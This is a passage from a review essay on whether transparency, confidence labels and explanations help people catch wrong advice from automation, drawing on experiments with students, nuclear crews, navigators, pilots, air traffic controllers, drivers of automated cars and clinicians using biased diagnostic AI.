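Other experiments with similar tasks found that transparency increased agreement with the automation's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in one of these, a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent automation rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The 2022 review, however, reported no experiment in which decision accuracy fell.

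The two vehicle experiments used different displays, so it is unclear why their results differed. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always study the extra information closely enough to verify the advice. A neat graph might then reassure people who haven't checked it against the map. Designers should therefore measure how often people accept wrong advice rather than rely on overall accuracy, which can rise while this more dangerous mistake stays just as common.

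### Confidence labels

A confidence label seems like a practical alternative to an explanation, because it takes only a second to read and could show people when to look more closely. In the vehicle experiment, the Recommender displayed its confidence level as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Students learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent.

The labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability ratings. But students did respond to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, by 0.47 standard deviations with the basic display and 0.31 with the fuller one, but also accepted less of its right advice, by 0.46 with either display, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They also took longer and reported more workload in these cases.

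Distrusting the "somewhat confident" advice could not by itself raise a student's score, because most of that advice was right. In 100 missions split evenly between the labels, the Recommender would be right in 45 of the 50 "highly confident" missions and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones. A student who always accepted its advice would get 75 right. If she rejected all of the "somewhat confident" advice, she would catch 20 errors but lose 30 right answers, and would score 65. To gain from the label, she had to use it as a cue to check the advice.

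Tatasciore and colleagues found no evidence that the combination worked best, even though the fuller display gave the user the means to check. This weakens the earlier argument for showing uncertainty so that a doctor knows when to read an explanation. It doesn't refute the argument, because the students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each mission, whereas a busy doctor has more need of help deciding where to look.

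Alarms that distinguish between possible and probable danger improved performance in earlier experiments where people were also doing a second task. Confidence displays also helped pilots in a study of icing decisions, where low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four, so pilots were usually right to disagree with it. A designer using confidence labels therefore needs to know how often advice with the lower label is wrong. If that advice is still usually right, the interface has to give the user a quick way to check it.

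### Varying the time and the stakes

Most of these experiments kept the time limit and the consequences constant, but three varied one of them or compared people who differed in their ability to pay attention. These three are more relevant to how explanation should change with risk.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to judge a vehicle proposed by an automated system. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effects of time pressure. An explanation can therefore still help someone in a moderate hurry. But a pilot has less than six seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance command, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help in the most urgent cases.

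*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) varied the level of risk. In high-risk missions, people checked the automation more, reported more workload and rejected more of its wrong advice. More transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but it reduced checking and removed the extra time that people otherwise took over high-risk decisions.

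The study counts the saved time and reduced checking as benefits, which is fair if people were repeating work the display had already done. Reduced checking is less reassuring if the automation can make mistakes that its display does not reveal, because people's own checks are then the only protection. In this experiment, higher stakes by themselves made people more careful, while more information made them faster but no more accurate. This is evidence against the simple rule that a more dangerous decision needs a fuller explanation. However, the "high risk" mission was imaginary, and people may behave differently when a real patient could die.

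*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) compared participants by their attentional control, roughly the ability to keep their attention on what matters. Transparency made participants with higher attentional control more accurate but did not benefit those with lower control. The experiment did not compare the same people when fresh and tired, but if tiredness or interruptions affect attention in a similar way, an explanation may help least on the shifts when mistakes are most likely.

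Telling people to be careful may not compensate for low transparency. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust in the automation was inappropriate got a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The message didn't make their use of the advice more accurate, but greater transparency did. The EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. An on-screen reminder would be an easy way to address that requirement, but this result gives little reason to expect it to prevent errors.

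### Control-room operators and ship navigators

Experiments with professionals are rarer, and they show more clearly how much the results depend on where the information appears. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

Two of the experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as an interlock, which blocks an unsafe action. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the component it was acting on, and further displays provided detailed monitoring. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews using these displays responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the plant, completed more of their goals and found the work less demanding.

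One of these experiments also tested spoken messages. Crews rated their situation awareness higher when the messages gave the reason for an equipment failure as well as naming what had failed. The ratings came from the SART questionnaire, so some of the improvement may reflect lower workload rather than better understanding.

In the remaining experiment, the automation ran procedures for the whole plant while the crew supervised a cold start-up. Additional displays showed which step it was carrying out, what it had done and what it would do next. Without them, the crew had to work out the state of the plant from its pressures, temperatures and other readings. The displays did not significantly change awareness, workload or success in completing the start-up, but crews with them detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's information less often.

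A likely explanation is that the displays drew attention away from the plant, since crews had to watch the automation and the process it controlled on separate screens. Skraaning and Jamieson stress the type of automation and advise against assuming that transparency will help with automation that carries out whole procedures. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of automation type from that of layout, because both changed together. Separating them would require an experiment that shows plant-wide automation on the same displays as the plant's readings and tests whether crews still miss deviations.

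In a later report on nuclear automation, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) go further and argue that some automation should stay in the background. Their example is a car's electronic stability control, which corrects a loss of grip without telling the driver how. An explanation would arrive too late to be useful and might distract the driver. Hidden automation has to work without the driver's help, even when a sensor gives it false data.

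The more recent experiment with ship navigators had a better result, at least when they had time. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The displays covered 16 traffic situations of varying complexity, at four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

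With more transparency, the navigators understood the situation better and did not report a higher mental workload. Complex traffic normally made it harder for them to understand what the system was doing, but transparency removed that disadvantage. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in time-critical applications.

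Workload ratings are not enough to judge an explanation, because a navigator may feel no busier and still take longer to understand the display. Ships often converge slowly enough that this delay does not matter.

The good design of the displays probably contributed to the low workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes the larger research project that included the experiment. Before the experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need, and then developed the displays in workshops with five. A manufacturer that only adds a text box to an existing screen should not expect the same result. In the experiment, the navigators had to interpret the system but did not command the ship, so the results are better evidence of how well they understood it than of whether they would stop a wrong manoeuvre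 in time.

### From the laboratory to real work

Meta-analyses of these experiments have had differing results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) as part of the evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their perceived workload. In one of several meta-analyses from her doctoral work at the University of Toronto, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Her result does not rule out a benefit, which could be too small or too variable to show up in ten studies.

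An average would be of limited use to designers anyway, because "transparency" has meant different things in different experiments. Skraaning and colleagues found that even experiments based on the same three-level SAT model differed in the information they put at each level, and sometimes put the same information at more than one level. They consider the model neither verified nor validated as a guide to design, and suggest that future tests include a control condition.

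Layout also complicates the results of the vehicle experiment. Besides revealing the Recommender's reasoning, the fuller display did the arithmetic, drew the scores as bars and put a green border around the better one. Students who saw the basic display had to combine the numbers themselves. They might have gained as much from a graph that did the same sums but didn't mention the Recommender. If so, the fuller display helped by doing the calculation, and an explanation in words would not have the same effect. An experiment could test this by giving one group the graph without the Recommender's reasoning and another group the reasoning in a short text.

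The experiment also differed from real work in ways that could make transparency look better or worse. The students had about 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions before they saw any advice. An expert might have found more of the errors, or might have ignored the graph and trusted experience. The students could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for their performance, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice counted equally against them, whereas a doctor may do far more harm by giving the wrong dose. The students learned at once whether the Recommender had been right. A doctor may find out days later that a dose was wrong, or never, and so has less chance to learn when to trust the program.

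The results from professionals make it less likely that only students benefit from transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency has generally improved performance in experiments with experts and more realistic tasks. The nuclear experiments also show that this benefit can disappear when the task changes. Jamieson and Skraaning report that, over twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of human performance have been of little use in predicting how people perform in complex process control. To find out whether an explanation will help, a designer has to test it with the intended users doing their actual job.

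The hardest difference to remove is how often the machine is wrong. Each student received about 50 wrong recommendations in 200 missions. If the Recommender had been wrong only 1 percent of the time, a student would have needed 5,000 missions to receive as many, which could take up to 35 hours at 25 seconds each. Experimenters therefore use unreliable machines to keep experiments short, but people who expect frequent errors have more reason to look for them.

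In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants were told before each block of missions how reliable the automation was. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but did not stop them from accepting it when reliability was high, possibly because they did not examine the information closely enough.

If this holds in real work, improving a program leaves fewer errors for an explanation to reveal and also makes users less likely to catch each one. Suppose the dosing program's error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent and the doctor comes to trust it, so that the explanation raises the chance of noticing an error by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The benefit of the explanation then shrinks thirtyfold, to 0.1 units. Even if a wrong dose did ten times as much harm, reading the explanation would no longer be worthwhile,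 because the benefit would be 1.0 units, less than the roughly 1.1 units lost by reading it.

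## Simulator studies with pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers

Simulator studies include some of the real-world conditions that the laboratory experiments left out. Participants fly or drive while they judge the machine's output, many of them do the job for a living, and a late response can end in a simulated stall or collision. The studies can also compare displays that describe the situation, such as by showing where ice has formed on an aircraft, with displays that tell the user what to do, such as lower the nose.

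### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice can make an aircraft stall by disturbing the airflow over the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power after a wing stall, but pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps after a tailplane stall. A pilot who misjudges where the ice is can therefore make the stall worse, often close to the ground.

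*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid. Performance dropped most with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. The paper concludes that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

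A likely reason is that a command lets the pilot act without working out the response. A pilot who is told only where the ice is must work it out, and may then notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies.

Despite the icing result, TCAS needs to issue commands, because a crew with five seconds to start a climb cannot work out the safest manoeuvre from a description of the traffic. The icing result is better read as a reason to validate commands more thoroughly than descriptions, because users are less able to recover from a wrong command.

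McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots could learn when to doubt a neural-network decision aid that would sometimes be wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence at each moment.

Pilots who were shown the aid's changing confidence level had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This improves error tolerance, because a pilot who has followed wrong advice can still save the aircraft by reversing the response early enough.

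Unlike the students' labels in the vehicle experiment, this display showed low confidence mostly when the advice was wrong. But a pilot who rejected all the low-confidence advice would still have discarded about 25 good recommendations in every 100. The display also offers no protection when a program gives wrong advice with high confidence. Neural networks do this often enough that designers should measure the rate before showing pilots a confidence figure.

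### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot choose one

Pilots usually have more time when they must decide where to land after something has gone wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied this decision with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. They flew an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside them that listed nearby airports and each one's runways, weather, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival.

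Eight pilots used each of four versions. The basic version showed only the list, and only in an emergency. A second version ranked the airports and recommended up to three. A third made no recommendations but was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, so that pilots could plan before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues call this continuous support. The fourth version combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

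Each pilot faced an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing there. When Hamburg closed, the software recommended Hanover, which is near and has good ground connections. But the software did not consider traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also go to Hanover and fill it up. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in the table. They counted pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as relying on the software too much.

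| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with the basic list |
|---|---|---|
| Basic list | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

A plausible recommendation swayed these pilots despite their professional training. Seven of the eight pilots with the basic list chose Berlin over Hanover, most of them because of the traffic at Hanover. Pilots who saw a recommendation knew just as much about air traffic, but most of them did not use that knowledge. Only two pilots in the recommendation group avoided Hanover because of traffic, and both were among the three who set the suggestions aside and thought of their own options.

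The numbers are small, however. The difference between six pilots and one is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but only with a one-sided test and no correction for making three comparisons. The difference between recommendations alone (six of eight pilots) and the combined version (three of eight) is not significant even with a one-sided test (P of about 0.16). The study therefore does not establish that continuous support prevents over-reliance, though it gives clearer evidence that recommendations can cause it.

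Continuous support introduced its own bias. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although pilots considered it perfectly usable. Pilots with the basic list dismissed the wetness in a few words or did not mention it. Several of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, and one said it had made Hanover look more attractive. A highlight takes almost no time to read, but it can make bad advice more persuasive, in which case d in the earlier formula becomes negative.

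The timing results also cast doubt on the idea that pilots decide faster when given an answer than when given information. After the engine failure, recommendations alone saved no more time than continuous support. In the medical emergency, pilots who had both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots who had only recommendations, though this result met only a looser standard of significance (P = 0.07). Six of the eight pilots in the combined group already had a plan in mind when the passenger fell ill, and the recommendation confirmed it. Pilots who had not prepared had to check the same recommendation from scratch.

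Preparation helped less when the emergency differed from what pilots had planned for. In the minutes they spent securing the failed engine, the aircraft flew on and their earlier assessment of nearby airports went out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they then needed a convenient airport near their destination.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful part was the quick overview of information they would otherwise have to gather from several places. Seventeen asked what the software had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A clear label on the fuel column would probably have helped these pilots more than an explanation of the ranking. A label also takes less time, since pilots can learn what the column means before the flight.

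Some of the pilots edited the software's criteria to see how the ranking changed. One tried to get his preferred airport recommended, failed, and reconsidered his choice. Editing the criteria is a useful form of explanation for pilots with ten minutes to decide, because it lets them test their own reasoning as well as the program's.

In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, which includes this study, Zhang (2025) also reports that pilots do not want to decide case by case whether a recommendation is right, because a system that needs constant checking burdens them more than it helps. Pilots can guard against wrong advice only if they check it. If they will not, the safeguard has to come from validation or from a design that does not depend on advice. Continuous support is one attempt at such a design.

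The thesis also describes an experiment in which 200 laypeople judged a person's profession from a short biography. Explanations reduced over-reliance on advice when the decision was easy but not when it was hard. People could use an explanation to confirm what they half knew, but it gave them little to check the advice against when they had no idea of the answer. If this carries over to the cockpit, explanations will be least useful in unfamiliar emergencies, where pilots most need help.

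### Explaining conflicts to air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically on long-distance routes. They plan several minutes ahead, so they often have time to see why a program suggests turning an aircraft. But they also watch many aircraft, and an explanation of one conflict takes attention away from the other aircraft.

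*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports a laboratory experiment on a basic judgement in air traffic control. Twenty-four participants each decided 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with advice that was right 90 percent of the time. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of how people make such decisions. In the model, advice slows the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, but people still need evidence from the traffic itself before they respond. If controllers decide in this way, designers should make sure the advice never makes the traffic harder to see.

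Controllers can also find software easier to accept if it solves problems as they would. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, tested this by showing controllers replays of either their own earlier solutions or a colleague's different ones, disguised as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which presents a planning algorithm for controllers, still cites the study. However, software that copies a controller's habits will also copy any bad ones, and the controller is unlikely to object to them.

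Recent work uses explanations more to examine the software than to persuade controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. A display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers noticed that Hawk was taking account of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one at a closing speed of only 12 knots. At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers considered the slower aircraft irrelevant.

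An instruction to change course would not have shown why Hawk was so cautious. A record of how often it kept aircraft apart would not have shown this either, because excessive caution keeps aircraft apart even as it wastes fuel and airspace. The developers can correct this error once, so that controllers don't have to detect it during their shifts.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes displays with a similar purpose. Controllers and instructors can move back and forth along a timeline to see how an agent classified each conflict, which strategy it chose and how the flight plans changed. The paper presents these displays for training, validation and review after an exercise, when no aircraft are waiting for instructions. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a regulated assessment framework to test such agents.

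*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) proposes to explain why a program that learns by trial and error recommends a particular action to keep aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The program's workings are otherwise opaque. To know whether such explanations make control safer, researchers would have to mix wrong advice with right advice and count how many conflicts controllers then miss. Comments from controllers watching a simulation can reveal a poor display, but they cannot show how many conflicts controllers would miss.

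### When a car fails without warning

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has less time than a controller and must watch for mistakes that the car has not detected. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a continuous display could help with these silent failures. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42. All had held a licence for at least two years and owned or were familiar with cars with driving automation.

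The drivers sat in a moving simulator that followed a route through a town. Twelve had no special display. Another twelve saw coloured boxes projected around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had detected. Twelve saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. The remaining twelve saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

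Every driver experienced six silent failures, with no alarm. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Drivers with the perception display could notice that a pedestrian had no box, and those with the plan display could notice that the green line ran through the pedestrian. Drivers with both could see the mismatch between the two displays.

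| Display | Self-rated awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| What the car perceived | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| What the car planned | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Drivers rated their awareness at 5.2 on average, and the highest rating was 7. The highest trust score was 91. Awareness was 0.45 points higher with the perception display alone than with both displays together (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.87). Wang and colleagues suggest that two overlays on the same view may have been too much to take in, which fits the prediction that visual tasks compete.

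The rise in trust is worrying because these cars had failed six times in a short drive, and each failure would have ended in a collision if the driver had not acted. Chen and colleagues wanted trust to fall when a display revealed that a system was unreliable. Here, drivers who could see the car's plan trusted the car more, even though the plan sometimes led into a hazard. The smooth green line may have made the car look competent, and it was correct for most of the drive.

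No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues then used a path analysis to test whether the displays had an indirect effect through awareness. In their model, the perception display raised awareness by 0.84, and each unit of awareness raised the model's measure of success by 0.51, so the indirect effect was 0.84 × 0.51, or 0.43. The indirect effect was 0.33 for the plan display and 0.21 for both together. All three indirect effects were statistically significant. The remaining direct effects were not, although the estimate for the plan display was negative and about as large as its indirect effect.

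This supports the idea that the displays help by improving awareness, but does not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to displays, but could not assign them to levels of awareness. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, so succeeding may have raised their ratings, rather than greater awareness helping them succeed. Freezing the simulation to question drivers before the outcome, as in SAGAT, would avoid this second problem.

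The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. It had only a 43% chance (power of 0.43) of detecting a medium-sized difference between displays. An earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues cite found that projecting the planned path on the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures.

The surroundings made a much larger difference. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view. By comparison, one extra point of self-rated awareness went with a response only 0.16 seconds earlier. Even if awareness caused the whole of that improvement, the 0.61 points gained from the perception display would give the driver about a tenth of a second, or 1.4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. (The paper's discussion describes awareness as higher at night, but its own results have it lower.)

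Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary, or 85 percent (although 48 drivers with six failures each would make 288 events). ISO 26262 requires at least 90 percent of drivers to be able to avoid the harm for a C2 rating, so a manufacturer with these results would have to assume the worst rating, C3. "Took over" meant only that the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake past a threshold before the collision. The average driver did so with 1.1 seconds left. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, and it needs about 12 to stop under hard braking. Drivers who were much slower than average would still have hit something.

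### How long a driver needs

If the car does detect its limits, it can issue a takeover request, and the main question is then how quickly the driver responds. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of 2.7 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows ten seconds, which seems ample compared with that average.

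But averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People respond faster when the danger is more urgent, and more slowly when they are holding a phone or looking away from the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong. Half needed more than 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road, and more than 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds. A time limit based on the average driver would be too short for slower drivers, so the car has to keep control until the driver responds, even if that takes longer than the regulation's minimum.

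Drivers can respond quickly to a takeover warning and still drive badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, compared warnings given five and seven seconds before a hazard. With less time, drivers decided more quickly but drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the handover. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers more than a kilometre in that time. A test that measures only how long the driver takes to touch the wheel therefore misses this period of unsettled steering.

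A driver who has just taken over is steering, checking the mirrors and working out what other cars are doing, so she may be less able to absorb an explanation than she was before the takeover request. If the car can predict that a motorway exit or roadworks will end automated driving in two minutes, it can give the reason while it is still driving. In *Transition to Manual*, the handover also went better when it came at a predictable time.

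### What the message should contain

*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known experiment on the wording of such messages. Participants used a driving simulator in which the car braked by itself. Just before it acted, a voice told some drivers how the car would act ("The car is braking"), others why ("Obstacle ahead"), and others both. A fourth group heard neither message.

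Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove poorly. Those who heard only the "why" message drove better and liked the message more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the car. A manufacturer that tests only customer satisfaction might therefore choose a less safe message.

The reason given to drivers was two words long and described the road rather than the software, so the result may not show that other kinds of reasons help in a hurry. "Obstacle ahead" helps the driver know where to look and what to prepare for, whereas "The car is braking" describes something she is about to feel anyway. "The camera's confidence has fallen below its threshold" would also be a reason, but it would not help her steer.

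Koo and colleagues' messages were also correct, and the car did the braking. In a silent failure, the car cannot give a correct reason. Two messages led to the safest driving in Koo and colleagues' study, while awareness was lower with two overlays in the silent-failure study. These findings are compatible because drivers can listen to a short spoken message while watching the road, whereas boxes and a green line take up part of the same view.

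Vibration alerts leave the eyes and ears free. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of them. Vibrating seats have shortened drivers' response times to takeover requests, and a steady vibration in one place has worked better than one that moves across the seat. Light, sound and vibration together produced the best takeovers of seven combinations tested. But one study of vibrating seats found that drivers who reacted faster also steered less steadily.

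In one experiment, 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles approached at almost the same time. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side each vehicle was coming from, or both. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also signalled whether the other drone was above or below.

| Interface | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
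|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Both versions with the vest significantly raised self-rated awareness, and neither significantly raised workload. Multiple resource theory predicts this, since touch does not compete with vision. However, the study's power to detect an effect on workload was only 0.39, so it could have missed a modest increase.

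The awareness scores also need caution because they come from SART, which depends partly on how busy people feel. In the vest-only condition, the screens were off and participants could not see any traffic, yet they rated their awareness higher than people who could see all of it. They may have felt sure of the answer because the vest had just given it to them. Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the study's analysis covers only the ratings, not the accuracy of those reports.

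The vest vibrated for every approaching vehicle and was never wrong, because the simulation had the position of each one. In a real car, the vibration would depend on the same sensors as the steering, so a pedestrian the car failed to detect would produce no vibration. Touch is a promising way to deliver a takeover request, but it cannot help with a silent failure unless the warning comes from a separate sensor. Participants also only watched and reported, without having to steer.

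These studies suggest that a good urgent request should engage more than one sense, be very short, and point to the hazard or the required action. An earlier, milder warning can also help. In one experiment that the Cranfield researchers cite, two-stage warnings improved drivers' awareness and reduced their stress compared with a single alert. The second warning should not take longer to read than the first, because the driver will have less time.

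### Professionals and ordinary drivers

Training gives professionals a procedure to follow. Many airlines teach pilots a sequence called FOR-DEC, which covers facts, options, risks and benefits before a decision, then execution and a check. The pilots in the diversion study fitted the tablet into this sequence without instruction. Drivers have no comparable procedure. The 48 drivers in the silent-failure study had a briefing and one practice failure, and most people get less preparation than that with a new car.

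How useful a description is also depends on the user's training. A pilot who learns that there is ice on the tailplane knows what to do about it. A driver who sees no box around a pedestrian has to know that a missing box means the car has not detected the pedestrian. Without being taught this, a driver might assume that the car has marked every danger and that everything else is safe. Hospital staff can similarly come to take the absence of a sepsis alert as reassurance. A display that only describes the situation therefore suits trained users best, and a car maker that uses one has to teach drivers what it means before their first drive.

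But expertise did not fully protect people from wrong advice. The pilots in the icing experiment did worse with a wrong aid than with none, and six of eight airline pilots followed a recommendation to an airport that was about to run out of space. None of these studies gave professionals and ordinary people the same task, so it is impossible to separate the effect of training from that of available time. The pilots choosing an airport had minutes and could prepare, while the drivers had about ten seconds from the first visible cue to the collision and mostly could not.

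### What a simulator leaves out

Participants in a simulator know they are not in physical danger. In the vehicle experiment on imaginary risk, people became more careful when the stakes were higher, so real danger might make drivers more attentive than they were in these studies. It might also make them freeze or brake too hard. The silent-failure simulator paused as soon as a driver took over, so it could not show whether a frightened driver would have swerved into another car.

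Simulators also pack rare events into a short session. The pilots in the diversion study had a median of 2,500 flying hours and had carried out a median of 1.5 diversions in their careers, but in the study they faced three in about 90 minutes. They expected something to go wrong, and they flew without the second pilot who would normally question a doubtful choice.

The drivers experienced a failure roughly every five minutes. If a real car failed silently once in 200 hours of driving, its owner would experience failures 2,400 times less often, with months of motorway journeys in between. The experiments with reliable automation suggest that people who rarely see errors look for them less. In an experiment in Zhang's thesis, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions spread over time. Both groups agreed with the AI more and over-relied on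 it more often as they went on. If a few dozen decisions can have this effect, drivers in their second year with the car would probably take over less often than the drivers in this study, who did so in 85 percent of failures.

Simulators are therefore more reliable for comparing two displays than for predicting how often drivers will fail on the road. Even the comparison may not hold on the road, because a display that helps an alert driver notice a missing box doesn't help a driver who has stopped looking.

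Researchers could make their tests more realistic by giving each driver a long, uneventful journey with a single unexpected failure near the end. But each driver would then provide one result instead of six. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a display cuts missed failures from 15 to 10 percent, a study would need about 680 drivers with the display and 680 without it, each spending an hour or more in a simulator for one ten-second event.

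## Experiments with clinicians using AI advice

The drivers in the silent-failure study had about ten seconds to notice a mistake, whereas a doctor with a patient's chart may have ten minutes, so an explanation has a better chance of helping the doctor reject wrong advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin for the examination while an experimenter played the nurse. They prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, then saw a program's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, with explanations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably longer at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. How useful they said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so asking doctors whether they find explanations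 useful won't settle whether explanations help them reject wrong advice.

### Explaining a biased program

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on a much larger group. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways.

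The clinicians assessed two vignettes without AI, to establish their unaided accuracy. Six more vignettes came with a program's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard program and three from programs that the researchers had deliberately biased, one of which gave every patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see an explanation, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

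Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 2.9 higher | 4.4 higher |
| Biased program | 11.3 lower | 9.1 lower |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased programs, but the 95 percent interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. Replacing a biased program with the standard one would have gained about 14 points without heatmaps.

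A hospital could easily miss this kind of bias. If a program without heatmaps were biased for one patient in five, then on these figures the clinicians' gains on the other four would almost exactly cancel the loss. Their average accuracy would barely change, even though their diagnoses of older patients got much worse.

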